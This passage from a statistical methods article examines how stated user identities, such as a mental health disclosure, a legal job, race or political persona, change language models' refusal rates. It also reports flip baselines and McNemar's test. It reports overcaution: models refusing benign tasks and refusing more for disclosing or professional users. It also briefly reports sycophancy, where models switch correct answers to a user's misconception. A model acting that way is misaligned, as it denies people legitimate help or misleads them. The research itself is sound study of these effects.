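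Model and task have clearly larger gaps than persona and wording, which are close to each other. Without the Black and White personas, which drew by far the most refusals, the persona gap shrinks to 1.49, smaller than the wording gap. The study also tested more personas than wordings, so an extreme result was more likely among the personas.

In some models, refusals depended strongly on the answer format. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52% of offensiveness prompts when it could answer freely, but only 17.3% across all three formats. About a third of the prompts allowed a free answer, so nearly all of its refusals came from that format, as did those of Gemma 2 9B. Phrasing also mattered among the free-answer prompts, where changing "given a text, would a … classify it as" to "a … would label this text as" cut the odds of refusal to about a fifth in the pooled regression.

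Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that "persona effects have been overestimated" and may be due to other factors. They note that earlier studies might have reached very different results with another task or model. Their data support this as a warning about method, but don't show that personas are harmless. The odds of refusal were nearly 14 times as high for the Black persona as for the atheist persona, the reference.

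A bigger obstacle to applying the result to personalization is that the persona is a third party whose opinion the model has to guess, rather than the user or a role for the model to play. The model is asked, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. If it declines, it may be avoiding a stereotype. If the user had mentioned being Muslim and then asked for the same classification, religion would be background information rather than the subject of the question, and the model might behave quite differently.

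The same problem affects the study's comparison with prompts that had no persona. Qwen 1.5 32B went from no refusals on the offensiveness task to 17.3% when a persona was present, and Gemma 2 9B rose by 13.15 points. The prompts without a persona were instructions such as "classify the following text as", while the prompts with a persona were questions about what somebody else would think. The increases therefore combine the effect of mentioning a group with the effect of changing the instruction to a question about that group's opinions. The study is more useful as a design to copy than as an estimate of how a user's identity affects refusals.

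### Rewording what users say about themselves

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested statements that do describe the user. They sent 1,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts, 200 in each of five categories such as violence and sex, to four small open models at temperature 0. Some prompts had no prefix. Others began with a claim to be a defense lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court, or with a jailbreak, a text meant to override the model's restrictions. The English refusal rates were as follows.

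| Model | No prefix | Defense lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Telling the model about a legal job made refusals more common, and for three of the models both increases were clearly larger than chance would explain. This might seem surprising, since a lawyer has good reasons to ask about crime. On Gemma and Apertus, the legal claims even led to more refusals than the jailbreak did.

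To check whether the wording caused the extra refusals, the researchers paraphrased each legal prefix, matching its length and style, and tested the paraphrases on the sexual category, which had the most refusals. Every paraphrase they report kept refusals well above the level with no prefix. For Llama, rewording changed each count by only one refusal in 200. For Apertus, it raised refusals from 34 to 57 with the lawyer prefix and from 29 to 55 with the supreme court prefix. Gemma refused 43 times with one wording of the supreme court prefix and 34 times with the other.

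In this one category, paraphrasing changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The main text's claim that exact phrasing doesn't significantly affect the results is too strong for Apertus. Whatever Apertus's baseline was, the paraphrased lawyer prefix added at least 1.7 times as many refusals as the original, because subtracting the same baseline from 57 and 34 can only increase their ratio.

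Kucherenko and colleagues also suggest that refusals rise with the authority of the institution the user claims to work for, since the supreme court prefix drew more refusals on average than the lawyer prefix. For Gemma, the gap was 6.6 points across all five categories. But rewording the supreme court prefix changed Gemma's refusal rate by 4.5 points in the category where they tested it, so much of the gap may come from the particular wording. Apertus also showed the opposite pattern, refusing more often with the lawyer prefix.

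Translation changed the effect even more. With both the prompts and the supreme court prefix in French, Apertus went from 1.4% to 25.1%. In German it went from 1.9% to 3.5%. The user's claim was the same in both languages, but a French-only study would have reported an effect about 15 times as large as a German-only study.

### One profile text is one stimulus

Psychologists call anything they show a participant a stimulus. A profile text is a single stimulus, even if the tester sends it with 10,000 requests. Yildirim's results, for example, directly show only the effect of the one sentence that disclosed a mental health condition. A tester can attribute them to the disclosed fact, rather than its wording, only if other ways of stating it have a similar effect.

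A little algebra shows why more requests don't solve this. Let *r<sub>fw</sub>* be the refusal rate when the profile states fact *f* in wording *w*. It has four parts:

$$r_{fw} = m + a_f + b_w + c_{fw}$$

Here *m* is the overall average, *a<sub>f</sub>* is the effect of the fact, *b<sub>w</sub>* is the effect of the wording, and *c<sub>fw</sub>* is whatever is peculiar to that fact in that wording. A tester who compares two facts in one wording measures

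$$r_{1w} - r_{2w} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1w} - c_{2w})$$

The wording effect *b<sub>w</sub>* cancels because both profiles share it, but the peculiarities don't cancel. More requests give the tester a more precise value for the whole right-hand side, but separating its two parts requires a second wording.

The simplest design has two facts and two wordings. The Apertus results come close to it, with the counts turned into percentages:

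| Claim about the user | Original wording | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense lawyer | 17.0% | 28.5% | 22.75% |
| Supreme court counsel | 14.5% | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| Average | 15.75% | 28.0% | |

The main effect of a factor is the difference between its averages. For the wording it is 28.0 − 15.75 = 12.25 points, and for the claim it is 22.75 − 21.0 = 1.75 points. The wording of the request therefore had about seven times as large an effect as the legal job the user claimed. The interaction is how much the effect of the claim depends on the wording. The lawyer prefix drew 2.5 points more refusals than the supreme court prefix in the original wording and 1.0 point more in the paraphrase, so the interaction is 1.5 points, or three refusals in 200. For Llama, the wording made a difference of half a point, the claim made a difference of two points, and there was no interaction.

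In both tables, the researchers paraphrased each prefix separately. The paraphrase column therefore contains two different rewrites, and part of the apparent interaction may only reflect that difference. A cleaner design would put both facts into the same sentences, such as "I am a nurse" and "I am an accountant" for one wording and "I work as a nurse" and "I work as an accountant" for the other.

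Two wordings can reveal a problem but are too few to measure it well. Apertus's refusal rate was 17.0% with one wording of the lawyer prefix and 28.5% with the other, which gives a rough estimate of 8 points for the standard deviation between wordings. If that estimate is right, averaging over four wordings would still leave an uncertainty of about 4 points from the choice of wording, and averaging over 16 would leave about 2. Because all the answers obtained with one wording share its effect, the analysis has to treat them as a cluster.

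The wordings also need to convey the same information about the user, including through their style. The paraphrases that Chataigner and colleagues tested included a formal style and African American English. If a tester rewrites a profile in that dialect, the model may infer the user's race, which adds a second fact to the profile. Averaging over very different styles can also hide their effects. On a test of social bias, paraphrasing changed the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by −0.12% overall, but by +1.92% for formal rewrites and −1.6% for synonym swaps. That test used multiple-choice answers, but changes in refusal rates could cancel out in the same way.

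If wording and content change together, a test can give the opposite of the correct result. Frias compared instructions that reversed the original meaning but kept most of the words with faithful versions that kept few. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the encoders scored every reversal as more similar to the original than every faithful version. Once the test included reversed and faithful versions at both high and low word overlap, the better encoders usually gave the faithful version the higher score. A personalization test would run the same risk if every profile that mentioned an illness were also longer or more emotional than the healthy ones.

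The anonymous condition has no profile to reword, so the tester can instead vary the wording of the request and check whether adding the profile has a similar effect each time. With two facts, four profile wordings and three request wordings, each request has 24 versions with a profile and three without. To test fewer versions, the tester can use the sampling method of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues and draw a few at random for each request, as long as every fact appears with every wording often enough across the whole set.

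## Per-prompt changes and overall rates

After running every prompt with and without a profile, a tester can compare the two refusal rates or look at which prompts flipped, meaning that the refusal decision changed. The refusal rate can stay level while dozens of prompts flip, and prompts can flip even when the profile has no effect.

### The paired table

A paired comparison tests every prompt under both conditions, so each prompt falls into one of four cells:

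| | Refusal without the profile | Answer without the profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal with the profile** | *a* | *b* |
| **Answer with the profile** | *c* | *d* |

For *N* prompts, the refusal rate is (*a* + *b*)/*N* with the profile and (*a* + *c*)/*N* without it. The change is

$$\frac{a+b}{N}-\frac{a+c}{N}=\frac{b-c}{N}$$

The change in the rate depends only on the difference between *b* and *c*, while the number of flips is their sum. The invented chatbot refused 30 of 100 requests from an anonymous user and 36 from a signed-in one. For the signed-in user, it may have refused the same 30 plus six more (*b* = 6, *c* = 0), or it may have refused 20 new requests and answered 14 that it had refused for the anonymous user (*b* = 20, *c* = 14).

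Near-perfect cancellation does occur in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two models with almost equal scores on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Only one of the two was right on 241 questions, 121 for one model and 120 for the other. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), adding narrative content to a case flipped 194 of 6,734 decisions, 106 from approval to denial and 88 the other way, which lowered the approval rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. That test ran at temperature 0.7, so sampling noise may account for some of the flips.

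### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain. If the profile has no effect, a prompt that flips is equally likely to flip in either direction, like a fair coin. The exact version of the test treats the flips as *b* + *c* coin tosses and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$\text{p-value}=2\sum_{x=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{x}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

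If *b* and *c* are equal, the p-value is 1. A split of 6 to 0 gives 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, while 20 to 14 gives 0.39. The same six-point rise can therefore be fairly good evidence of an effect or hardly any, depending on how many prompts flipped. With five flips or fewer, the exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if they all go the same way.

The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated that it would find a nonexistent effect at most slightly over 3% of the time, even with 100 pairs, although the threshold allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. The choice can matter in a small study. In one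 of their examples, seven of 21 children developed oversensitive airways after a transplant and one child recovered from them. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039.

A low p-value is evidence that the refusal rate changed, but it doesn't show whether the profile's facts, its wording or the extra text caused the change. It also doesn't measure the size of the change, since six flips in one direction give a p-value of 0.031 whether the tester ran 100 prompts or 10,000. A high p-value doesn't show that the profile had no effect. If 20 prompts flip in each direction, the p-value is 1, even if the profile caused all 40 flips.

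The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten runs or ten paraphrases of one prompt can't count as ten separate prompts.

### How many flips to expect when nothing changes

Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 prompts and refuses each of the other 20 half the time. Its average refusal rate is 90%. If a tester runs the whole set twice without changing anything, the 80 prompts are refused both times. Each of the other 20 has a 25% chance of going from refusal to answer and the same chance of going from answer to refusal. The two runs will therefore differ on about 10 prompts, and on between 6 and 14 prompts 96% of the time.

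In general, if the model refuses prompt *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected number of flips between two identical runs is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}2p_i(1-p_i)$$

The tester can estimate this by running each prompt several times and finding the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If the model refuses a prompt in three of ten runs, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the estimate for that prompt is 0.47. Larsen's reported flip rates would be too high for this purpose because they rise with the number of runs.

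Excess flips are the flips beyond this baseline. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show how they relate to the size of an effect. Let *p* be the probability that the model refuses a prompt without the profile and *q* the probability with it. The chance of a flip between one run of each is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2}+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average of the two conditions' baselines, and the second is the square of the profile's effect. Squaring makes small effects very hard to detect, because a profile that raises a refusal probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the chance of a flip.

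If the profile raises the refusal probability of the 20 borderline prompts from 0.5 to 0.7, the refusal rate goes from 90% to 94%, but the expected number of flips is still 10. Their direction changes from about five each way to seven new refusals and three new answers. The baseline averaged over both conditions is 9.2 flips, so the excess is 0.8, far too small to notice in one comparison. If the tester had measured the baseline only without the profile, the excess would be zero.

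Adding the profile can even reduce the expected number of flips. If the model refused those 20 prompts 80% of the time without the profile and always refused them with it, the expected number would fall from 6.4 to 4. A flip count at or below the baseline is therefore not evidence that the profile has no effect.

Ignoring the baseline can be just as misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four invented medical cases through a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. When they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, six of 24 decisions differed from the reference run. When they repeated the reference description word for word, five differed. But after a refusal in the reference run, the researchers had sent one prompt again with added text about the cases being synthetic, so some of the differences in both comparisons may come from that rewording.

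They then reran 16 cases ten times each with nothing changed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of the pairs of decisions disagreed. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances, so using 8.7% as the baseline for every kind of decision would have been too high for the first and too low for the second.

An apparent effect sometimes disappears once testers include the baseline. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested whether changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions changes the answers of closed commercial models. Reordering generally changed an answer about as often as asking the same question again did. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after a repeat.

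### Starting from what the model refused once

Some metrics cover only the prompts that the model refused without the profile and measure how many of them it answers with the profile. In the example with 20 borderline prompts, the first run gives about 90 refusals, 80 from the certain prompts and 10 from the borderline ones. On a second run with nothing changed, the model will answer about five of those 90. A tester who had added a profile for the second run might report that the profile removed 5.6% of refusals.

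About five of the ten prompts that the model answered the first time will become refusals on the second run, so the overall rate stays at 90%. The metric leaves out those prompts. The same selection error affected Jordan's choice of prompts with mixed results, but here it is part of the metric's definition.

*Are You Sure?* (2023) used an early metric of this kind, the share of initially correct answers that a model changes when the user challenges it. It also defined the share of wrong answers that change and the net change in accuracy, so changes in both directions are visible.

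A recent example comes from Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and stored them in three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They then put a related multiple-choice question to the model along with the retrieved memories. Their main metric, strict sycophancy, is

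$$P(y_i=y_i^{*}\mid y_i^{0}=\hat{y}_i)$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the model's answer with the memories, *y<sub>i</sub>*\* is the wrong option that fits the misconception, *y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>0</sup> is the model's answer to the bare question, and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the correct answer. The metric is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's mistake. The corresponding metric for lost refusals is the share of initial refusals that switch to an answer.

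Each evaluation establishes the initial answer with a single query. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which reduces the selection error but doesn't eliminate it, and averaged the results over three or five runs. Averaging makes the figure more precise but leaves the selection error in place, since each run still relies on one initial answer. Their results for GPT-5.2, from March 2026, give an idea of how large the error is:

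| Questions | Bare question again | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.0% | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The first column would be zero if the model always repeated its initial answer, so it serves as a baseline for the metric. For the moral dilemmas, the baseline is tiny compared with the effect of memory. For science and medicine, it is half the MemOS figure and more than a third of each of the other two, though it is uncertain because there were so few switches.

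Bensal and colleagues mainly compare memory with the full chat history. This is sound because both figures contain much the same selection error, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. On the science questions, the increase was significant under McNemar's test for Mem0 and Zep but not for MemOS (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The error can be much larger for models whose refusals are unstable. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, gave small models questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain enough information to answer. The right response is to choose "unknown", which Rath counts as a refusal. At temperature 0.3, rerunning the models with new seeds turned 27% of OLMo-2-1B's refusals into stereotyped answers, but only 0.3% of Gemma-2-2B's. After further training on ordinary instructions, about 37% of OLMo-2-1B's original refusals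 became stereotyped answers, but only 10 or 11 percentage points of that were beyond what a rerun would produce.

Subtracting the result of a fresh anonymous run on the same prompts removes the selection error. Using *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* for each prompt's refusal probability without and with the profile, the corrected metric estimates

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-q_i)-\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(p_i-q_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

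This is an average of the drop in refusal probability that gives more weight to prompts the model usually refuses. It is zero when the profile has no effect, but it can also be zero when the profile has opposite effects on different prompts, so it doesn't solve the problem of cancellation.

### Choosing a measure

The difference in refusal rates is the right measure of a profile's overall effect. It grows in proportion to the effect rather than to its square, and one run per condition is enough to test it if there are many prompts.

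A tester can also compare refusal rates within a particular group of requests or users, as long as they choose the group in advance. For example, a tester who suspects that a chatbot refuses more medical questions from users who disclose a mental health condition can compare the rates for only those questions and users.

Finding which requests or users are affected, without already suspecting particular ones, takes repeated runs in both conditions. If a profile made the model always refuse 10 of the 20 borderline prompts and always answer the other 10, the refusal rate would stay at 90%. Single runs with and without the profile would differ on about 10 prompts, just as they would if the profile did nothing, and McNemar's test would usually find no effect. With 10 runs per condition, the effect would be obvious, because prompts that the model refused about 5 times in 10 without the profile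 would be refused every time or never with it.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used this approach to test how irrelevant text affects the accuracy of models' answers. They ran each question 20 times with the text and 20 times without it. On one set of difficult exam questions, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points. But after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the noise, its accuracy on individual questions had moved up or down by an average of 2.4 points, and had fallen by 10 points on the tenth of questions that the text harmed most.

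Zhang and colleagues needed to subtract it because picking out the worst-affected questions is another form of selection, and some questions will seem badly affected only because of unlucky runs. As a further check, they ranked the questions using some of the runs and measured the change using others. A tester who finds ten prompts that a profile seems to affect can do the same by rerunning those ten with and without the profile and measuring the change from the new runs alone.

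## Profiles that differ in one fact

Repeated runs can show that a profile changed some refusals, but most profiles contain many facts. To find out whether one fact matters, a tester compares two matched profiles, which are identical except for that fact. All other conditions also stay the same, including the request, the system message, the model's tools and the profile's position in the input.

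Replacing a fact in a profile keeps the two versions more closely matched than adding one. "I am 17 years old" and "I am 47 years old" have the same length and form, so length and form can't explain a difference in refusals. Adding "I am 17 years old" to a profile that gave no age also makes the profile longer and more personal.

The request has to stay fixed because changing it can easily have a larger effect than changing the profile. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* reworded requests to carry out misconduct as questions about whether the act was acceptable. Refusals by eight models rose from 52% to 88%, an increase more than four times as large as the effect of stating the requester's motivation.

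### What one fact brings with it

Even a perfectly matched pair of profiles may differ in more than the tester intended, because a model can infer other things from a single fact, such as age. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about abortion, using 627 personas. The model refused for 60% of the personas aged 15 to 18 (21 of 35), but for only 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. The explanation in some refusals was that the prompt involved a minor, so age mattered partly because of the legal status it implied.

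These personas were not matched, and the model also refused for 61.2% of those who had not finished high school. Most people aged 15 to 18 haven't finished high school, so the data can't separate the effects of age and schooling. Matched profiles could separate them, but some would have to describe unlikely people, such as a 16-year-old with a college degree, and the model might react to how unusual they are.

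How a profile conveys a fact matters too. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scored answers to children's questions for safety. Compared with questions that gave no sign of the user's age, scores were 0.887 points higher when the question's wording implied a child and 1.667 points higher when the system message stated it explicitly. These two conditions aren't fully matched, because the information also moved from the question to the system message.

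A fact may also matter less than a trigger word, a word that makes a model cautious wherever it appears. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) added the line "User feature: user is a teen" to requests for recommendations. The model Qwen3.5-4B protected teenagers less well when the request lacked a word such as "explicit" or "vulgar", even though it had the same information about the user. The same gap appeared with each of six other descriptions, from "user is a child" to "user is a sophomore in high school".

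Some facts about the speaker change what a request means. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared requests for humor about a group with and without the speaker's identity. Its measure of the change in refusals was +20.0% for Claude when a straight speaker targeted bisexual people, and +16.25% for DeepSeek when a White speaker targeted Hispanic people. Identifying the speaker as blind reduced refusals, with an average change of −15.6%. The paper objects that in both cases the models judged the person rather than the request. But the person and the request are hard to separate here, since the same joke can come across differently depending on who tells it.

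### Early work with unmatched bios

An early study of how user identity affects refusals used whole bios, which differed in more than one fact. Li, Chen and Saphra (June 2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a short introduction, such as one from a Minnesota Vikings fan named Sarah, followed by a sensitive request, such as how people cheat on tests. ChatGPT wrote five introductions for each identity. The researchers kept only borderline requests, those that the model refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 test personas.

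The clearest result concerned politics. GPT-3.5 refused 44% of conservative-leaning requests when the persona was conservative and 76% when it was liberal. It refused 68% of liberal-leaning requests when the persona was conservative and 40% when it was liberal. On a request for a policy to arm all teachers, it refused liberal personas 37 times out of 50 and conservative personas never. This reversal is good evidence that the model responded to the stated politics, because if one set of bios had been longer or more emotional, it would probably have raised refusals for both kinds of request.

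The results for age, gender and ethnicity are weaker. GPT-3.5 refused requests for prohibited information more often when the persona was younger, female or Asian American, but the bios also differed in other ways. The Asian American personas always named the country their family came from, while Black and White personas might not, and only the female personas stated their gender.

Li and colleagues checked how much this might matter by comparing two sets of Black personas with each other, and two sets of White personas. On requests for prohibited information, refusal rates differed significantly between sets with the same identity, so the particular bios could explain some of the demographic differences on those requests. On political requests, refusal rates did not differ significantly between sets, though two comparisons are too few to rule out a difference.

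The study is also a good example of how much a model can infer from a seemingly trivial fact. GPT-3.5 refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5% on prohibited information, 7% on right-leaning requests and 10% on left-leaning ones. To test whether the model was inferring politics, the researchers compared each persona's pattern of refusals with those of the openly political personas. If *r<sub>k</sub>* lists the refusal rates of persona *k* on every request, and *r<sub>C</sub>* and *r<sub>L</sub>* are the average lists for conservatives and liberals, the score is

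$$G_k=\rho(r_k,r_C)-\rho(r_k,r_L)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between two lists. A higher score means that the model treated the persona more like a conservative. Across football teams, the score had a correlation of 0.42 with how Republican each team's fans were in a survey, so politics explains part of the pattern but far from all of it. Among the five Hispanic personas, four scored between −0.280 and −0.212, while the Cuban American one scored −0.054. Cuban Americans do lean more Republican than other Hispanic voters, but with one Cuban American bio, nobody can tell whether the model inferred this or responded to something else in the text.

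### Adding one sentence about mental health

Yildirim's study came much closer to a matched comparison. Its ordinary and disclosure bios both end with "Here is what I want you to do:" and the only difference is that the disclosure bio adds the sentence "I have a mental health condition," which makes it six words longer. The study used the same tools and scoring for both.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) paired each harmful task with a benign one on the same topic. In one pair, the model must order a fake passport on the dark web in the harmful task and report a lost passport to a consulate in the benign one. The models tested in 2024 almost never refused the benign tasks. In Yildirim's study, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 49 of the 176 benign tasks even without a bio.

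These are the refusal rates on benign tasks for all eight models. Newer models have since replaced them. The p-values come from McNemar's test on the disclosure alone, and the q-values are those p-values corrected for testing eight models.

| Model | No bio | Ordinary bio | Bio with disclosure | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% | 0.077 | 0.307 |
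| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 0.302 | 0.805 |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT 5-mini | 11.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.500 | 1.000 |

For Opus 4.5, the ordinary bio added 18 refusals and the disclosure added another 14. After correction, the effect of the ordinary bio remained significant for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the effect of the disclosure did not remain significant for any model.

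The disclosure may still have had an effect. It added a net 29 refusals across all eight models, 27 of them from the three Claude models. Anthropic's models may well have shared a sensitivity to the sentence. But the idea of grouping them came only from seeing the results, and all three models worked on the same tasks, so their results aren't three independent confirmations.

On harmful tasks, the disclosure raised refusals for six models and lowered them for GPT 5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest rise was 6.2 points, for GPT 5.2. In a third setting, Yildirim added a jailbreak to the harmful tasks, and the changes ranged from a rise of 8.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash to a drop of 9.1 points for GPT 5-mini. None of these changes was significant after correction either.

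### Reconstructing the flips

Yildirim reports the change in Opus 4.5's refusal rate but not how many tasks flipped in each direction, which can be inferred from the published figures. With the disclosure, new refusals outnumbered new answers by 14. In the exact version of McNemar's test, a split of 20 to 6 gives a p-value of 0.009, 21 to 7 gives 0.0125, and 22 to 8 gives 0.016. Only 21 to 7 rounds to the reported 0.013. It also fits the reported q-value, because the correction multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, and 8 × 0.0125 is 0.100. The full table for Opus 4.5 on benign tasks is therefore almost certainly the one below, though this is an inference, not a published result.

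| | Refusal with the ordinary bio | Answer with the ordinary bio |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal with the disclosure** | 60 | 21 |
| **Answer with the disclosure** | 7 | 88 |

The p-value of 0.013 probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the tasks as independent. According to *When Refusals Fail* (2025), the 176 tasks are versions of only 44 unique ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote each task in a detailed and a more open-ended form, then made a copy of each form with a hint about which tool to use first. A model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. If all four versions always flipped together, the 28 flips would count as only seven independent ones, and even a 6-to-1 split among seven gives a p-value of 0.125. The versions probably flip together some of the time, but not always. The result for the ordinary bio has the same problem, but that effect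 was larger.

Yildirim doesn't state the temperature or the number of runs per task. The reported refusal rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 176, and McNemar's test requires a single yes-or-no result for each task in each condition. Both facts are consistent with one run per task but don't prove it.

With only one run, we can't tell how many of the 28 flips would have happened anyway. Chance flips also occur outside text. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same image-editing request. Chance flips may be more common in multi-step tasks, since AgentHarm counts a refusal at any point, even after the model has used some tools.

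The seven tasks that went from refusal to answer give a rough idea of the noise. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that Opus 4.5 refuses task *i* with the ordinary bio and *p′<sub>i</sub>* the probability with the disclosure. If the disclosure never makes a refusal less likely, then

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p'_i)\le\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the expected number of tasks that change from refusal to answer when the tester adds the disclosure, and the observed number was seven. The right side is the expected number when the tester runs the ordinary bio twice. That rerun would also produce about as many changes from answer to refusal, for a total of roughly 14 or more changes. Around seven of the 21 new refusals might therefore have appeared without the disclosure, and a single run can't show which ones. This estimate is rough because seven is a small count and the disclosure may have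 made some refusals less likely.

Rerunning the ordinary bio would replace this estimate with a measurement. Doing so at the same time as the disclosure run would also reveal any shift caused by a model update between the two conditions.

### Other health conditions

Yildirim replaced "mental health condition" with "chronic health condition" or "physical disability" to see whether any health-related sentence would have the same effect. These bios match the disclosure bio more closely than the ordinary one does, because each has the extra sentence in the same place. The table gives the percentage-point change in refusals relative to the ordinary bio.

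| Tasks | Condition disclosed | DeepSeek 3.2 | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Mental health | −0.6 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Benign | Chronic health | −0.6 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| Benign | Physical disability | −0.6 | −4.0 | −1.7 |
| Harmful | Mental health | +5.1 | +6.2 | +1.7 |
| Harmful | Chronic health | +2.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| Harmful | Physical disability | +2.3 | +4.0 | +1.1 |

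The mental health sentence led to the most refusals in every comparison except on DeepSeek's benign tasks, where all three sentences tied. But no change in the table was significant after correction, and neither was any direct comparison between two conditions. The direct comparison closest to significance was on benign tasks for Sonnet 4.5, whose refusal rate was 4.5 points higher with the mental health sentence than with the physical disability one (p = 0.021, q = 0.064).

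The comparison also left out Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the two models with the largest increases on benign tasks. The refusal changes for the mental health sentence are identical to those in the main experiment, so the comparison isn't a second test of that sentence. Yildirim appears to have reused the main experiment's runs.

Completion scores give slightly more support for an effect specific to mental health. DeepSeek 3.2 scored 3.7 points higher on benign tasks with the chronic health sentence than with the mental health one, a significant difference after correction (q = 0.030). The difference can't be due to refusals, since DeepSeek refused the same number of tasks with both sentences.

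Yildirim doesn't settle on a mechanism or claim that stigma drives the results. Besides the earlier keyword and instruction explanations, the model, or a safety system around it, may treat the disclosure as a sign that the user is vulnerable and apply stricter rules. More matched sentences could help distinguish a keyword effect from a response to vulnerability. "I do not have a mental health condition" and "My brother has a mental health condition" both keep the keyword without saying that the user has a condition. If both raised refusals as much as the original disclosure, the keyword would be a likelier cause than the user's vulnerability.

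### Changing one word

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) replaces a fact instead of adding one. Its bio reads "I'm White Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this", and the other versions replace "White" with "Black" or "Singaporean". Once per profile, each model was asked to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 fragments, which were the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion or politics.

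One of the two models, Qwen 3 VL 8B, never refused. For the other, Gemma 3 12B, the Black bio raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 points relative to the White bio, and the Singaporean bio lowered it by 1.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant. Because only one word changed between bios, these results are better evidence that a stated identity affects refusals than results from the unmatched bios of Li and colleagues.

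This result depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals across all conditions, only 38 were explicit, such as "I cannot". Haq and Saldías call the other 1,705 soft refusals, which include asking the user for the full prompt. They count these because the user still doesn't get an answer. That is reasonable for measuring quality of service, but a request for the rest of an unfinished sentence may simply reflect confusion about the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence for their explanation that naming a group activates aggressive safety filters. The White bio had the most explicit refusals, with 15.

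As in Yildirim's study, much of the increase came with having any bio. Gemma gave 95 soft refusals with no bio and 630 with the Black bio. Subtracting the other published counts leaves 848 for the White and Singaporean bios together, an average of 424 each. With about 2,200 answers per profile, the soft refusal rate was roughly 4% with no bio, an average of 19% with the White and Singaporean bios, and 29% with the Black bio. Compared with no bio, the rate was therefore about 24 points higher with the Black bio and about 15 points higher on average with the other two. The bios also added a job, a gender and the words "I need help with this", any of which might have contributed.

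Haq and Saldías found 706 fragments that Gemma refused under some profiles and answered under others, and they argue that the stated race was the trigger. Some of those mixed results could be sampling noise, since each profile got only one answer per fragment, and others could come from including a bio at all. The 7.5-point difference between the Black and White bios is much stronger evidence, because random flips would tend to cancel out over more than 2,000 fragments.

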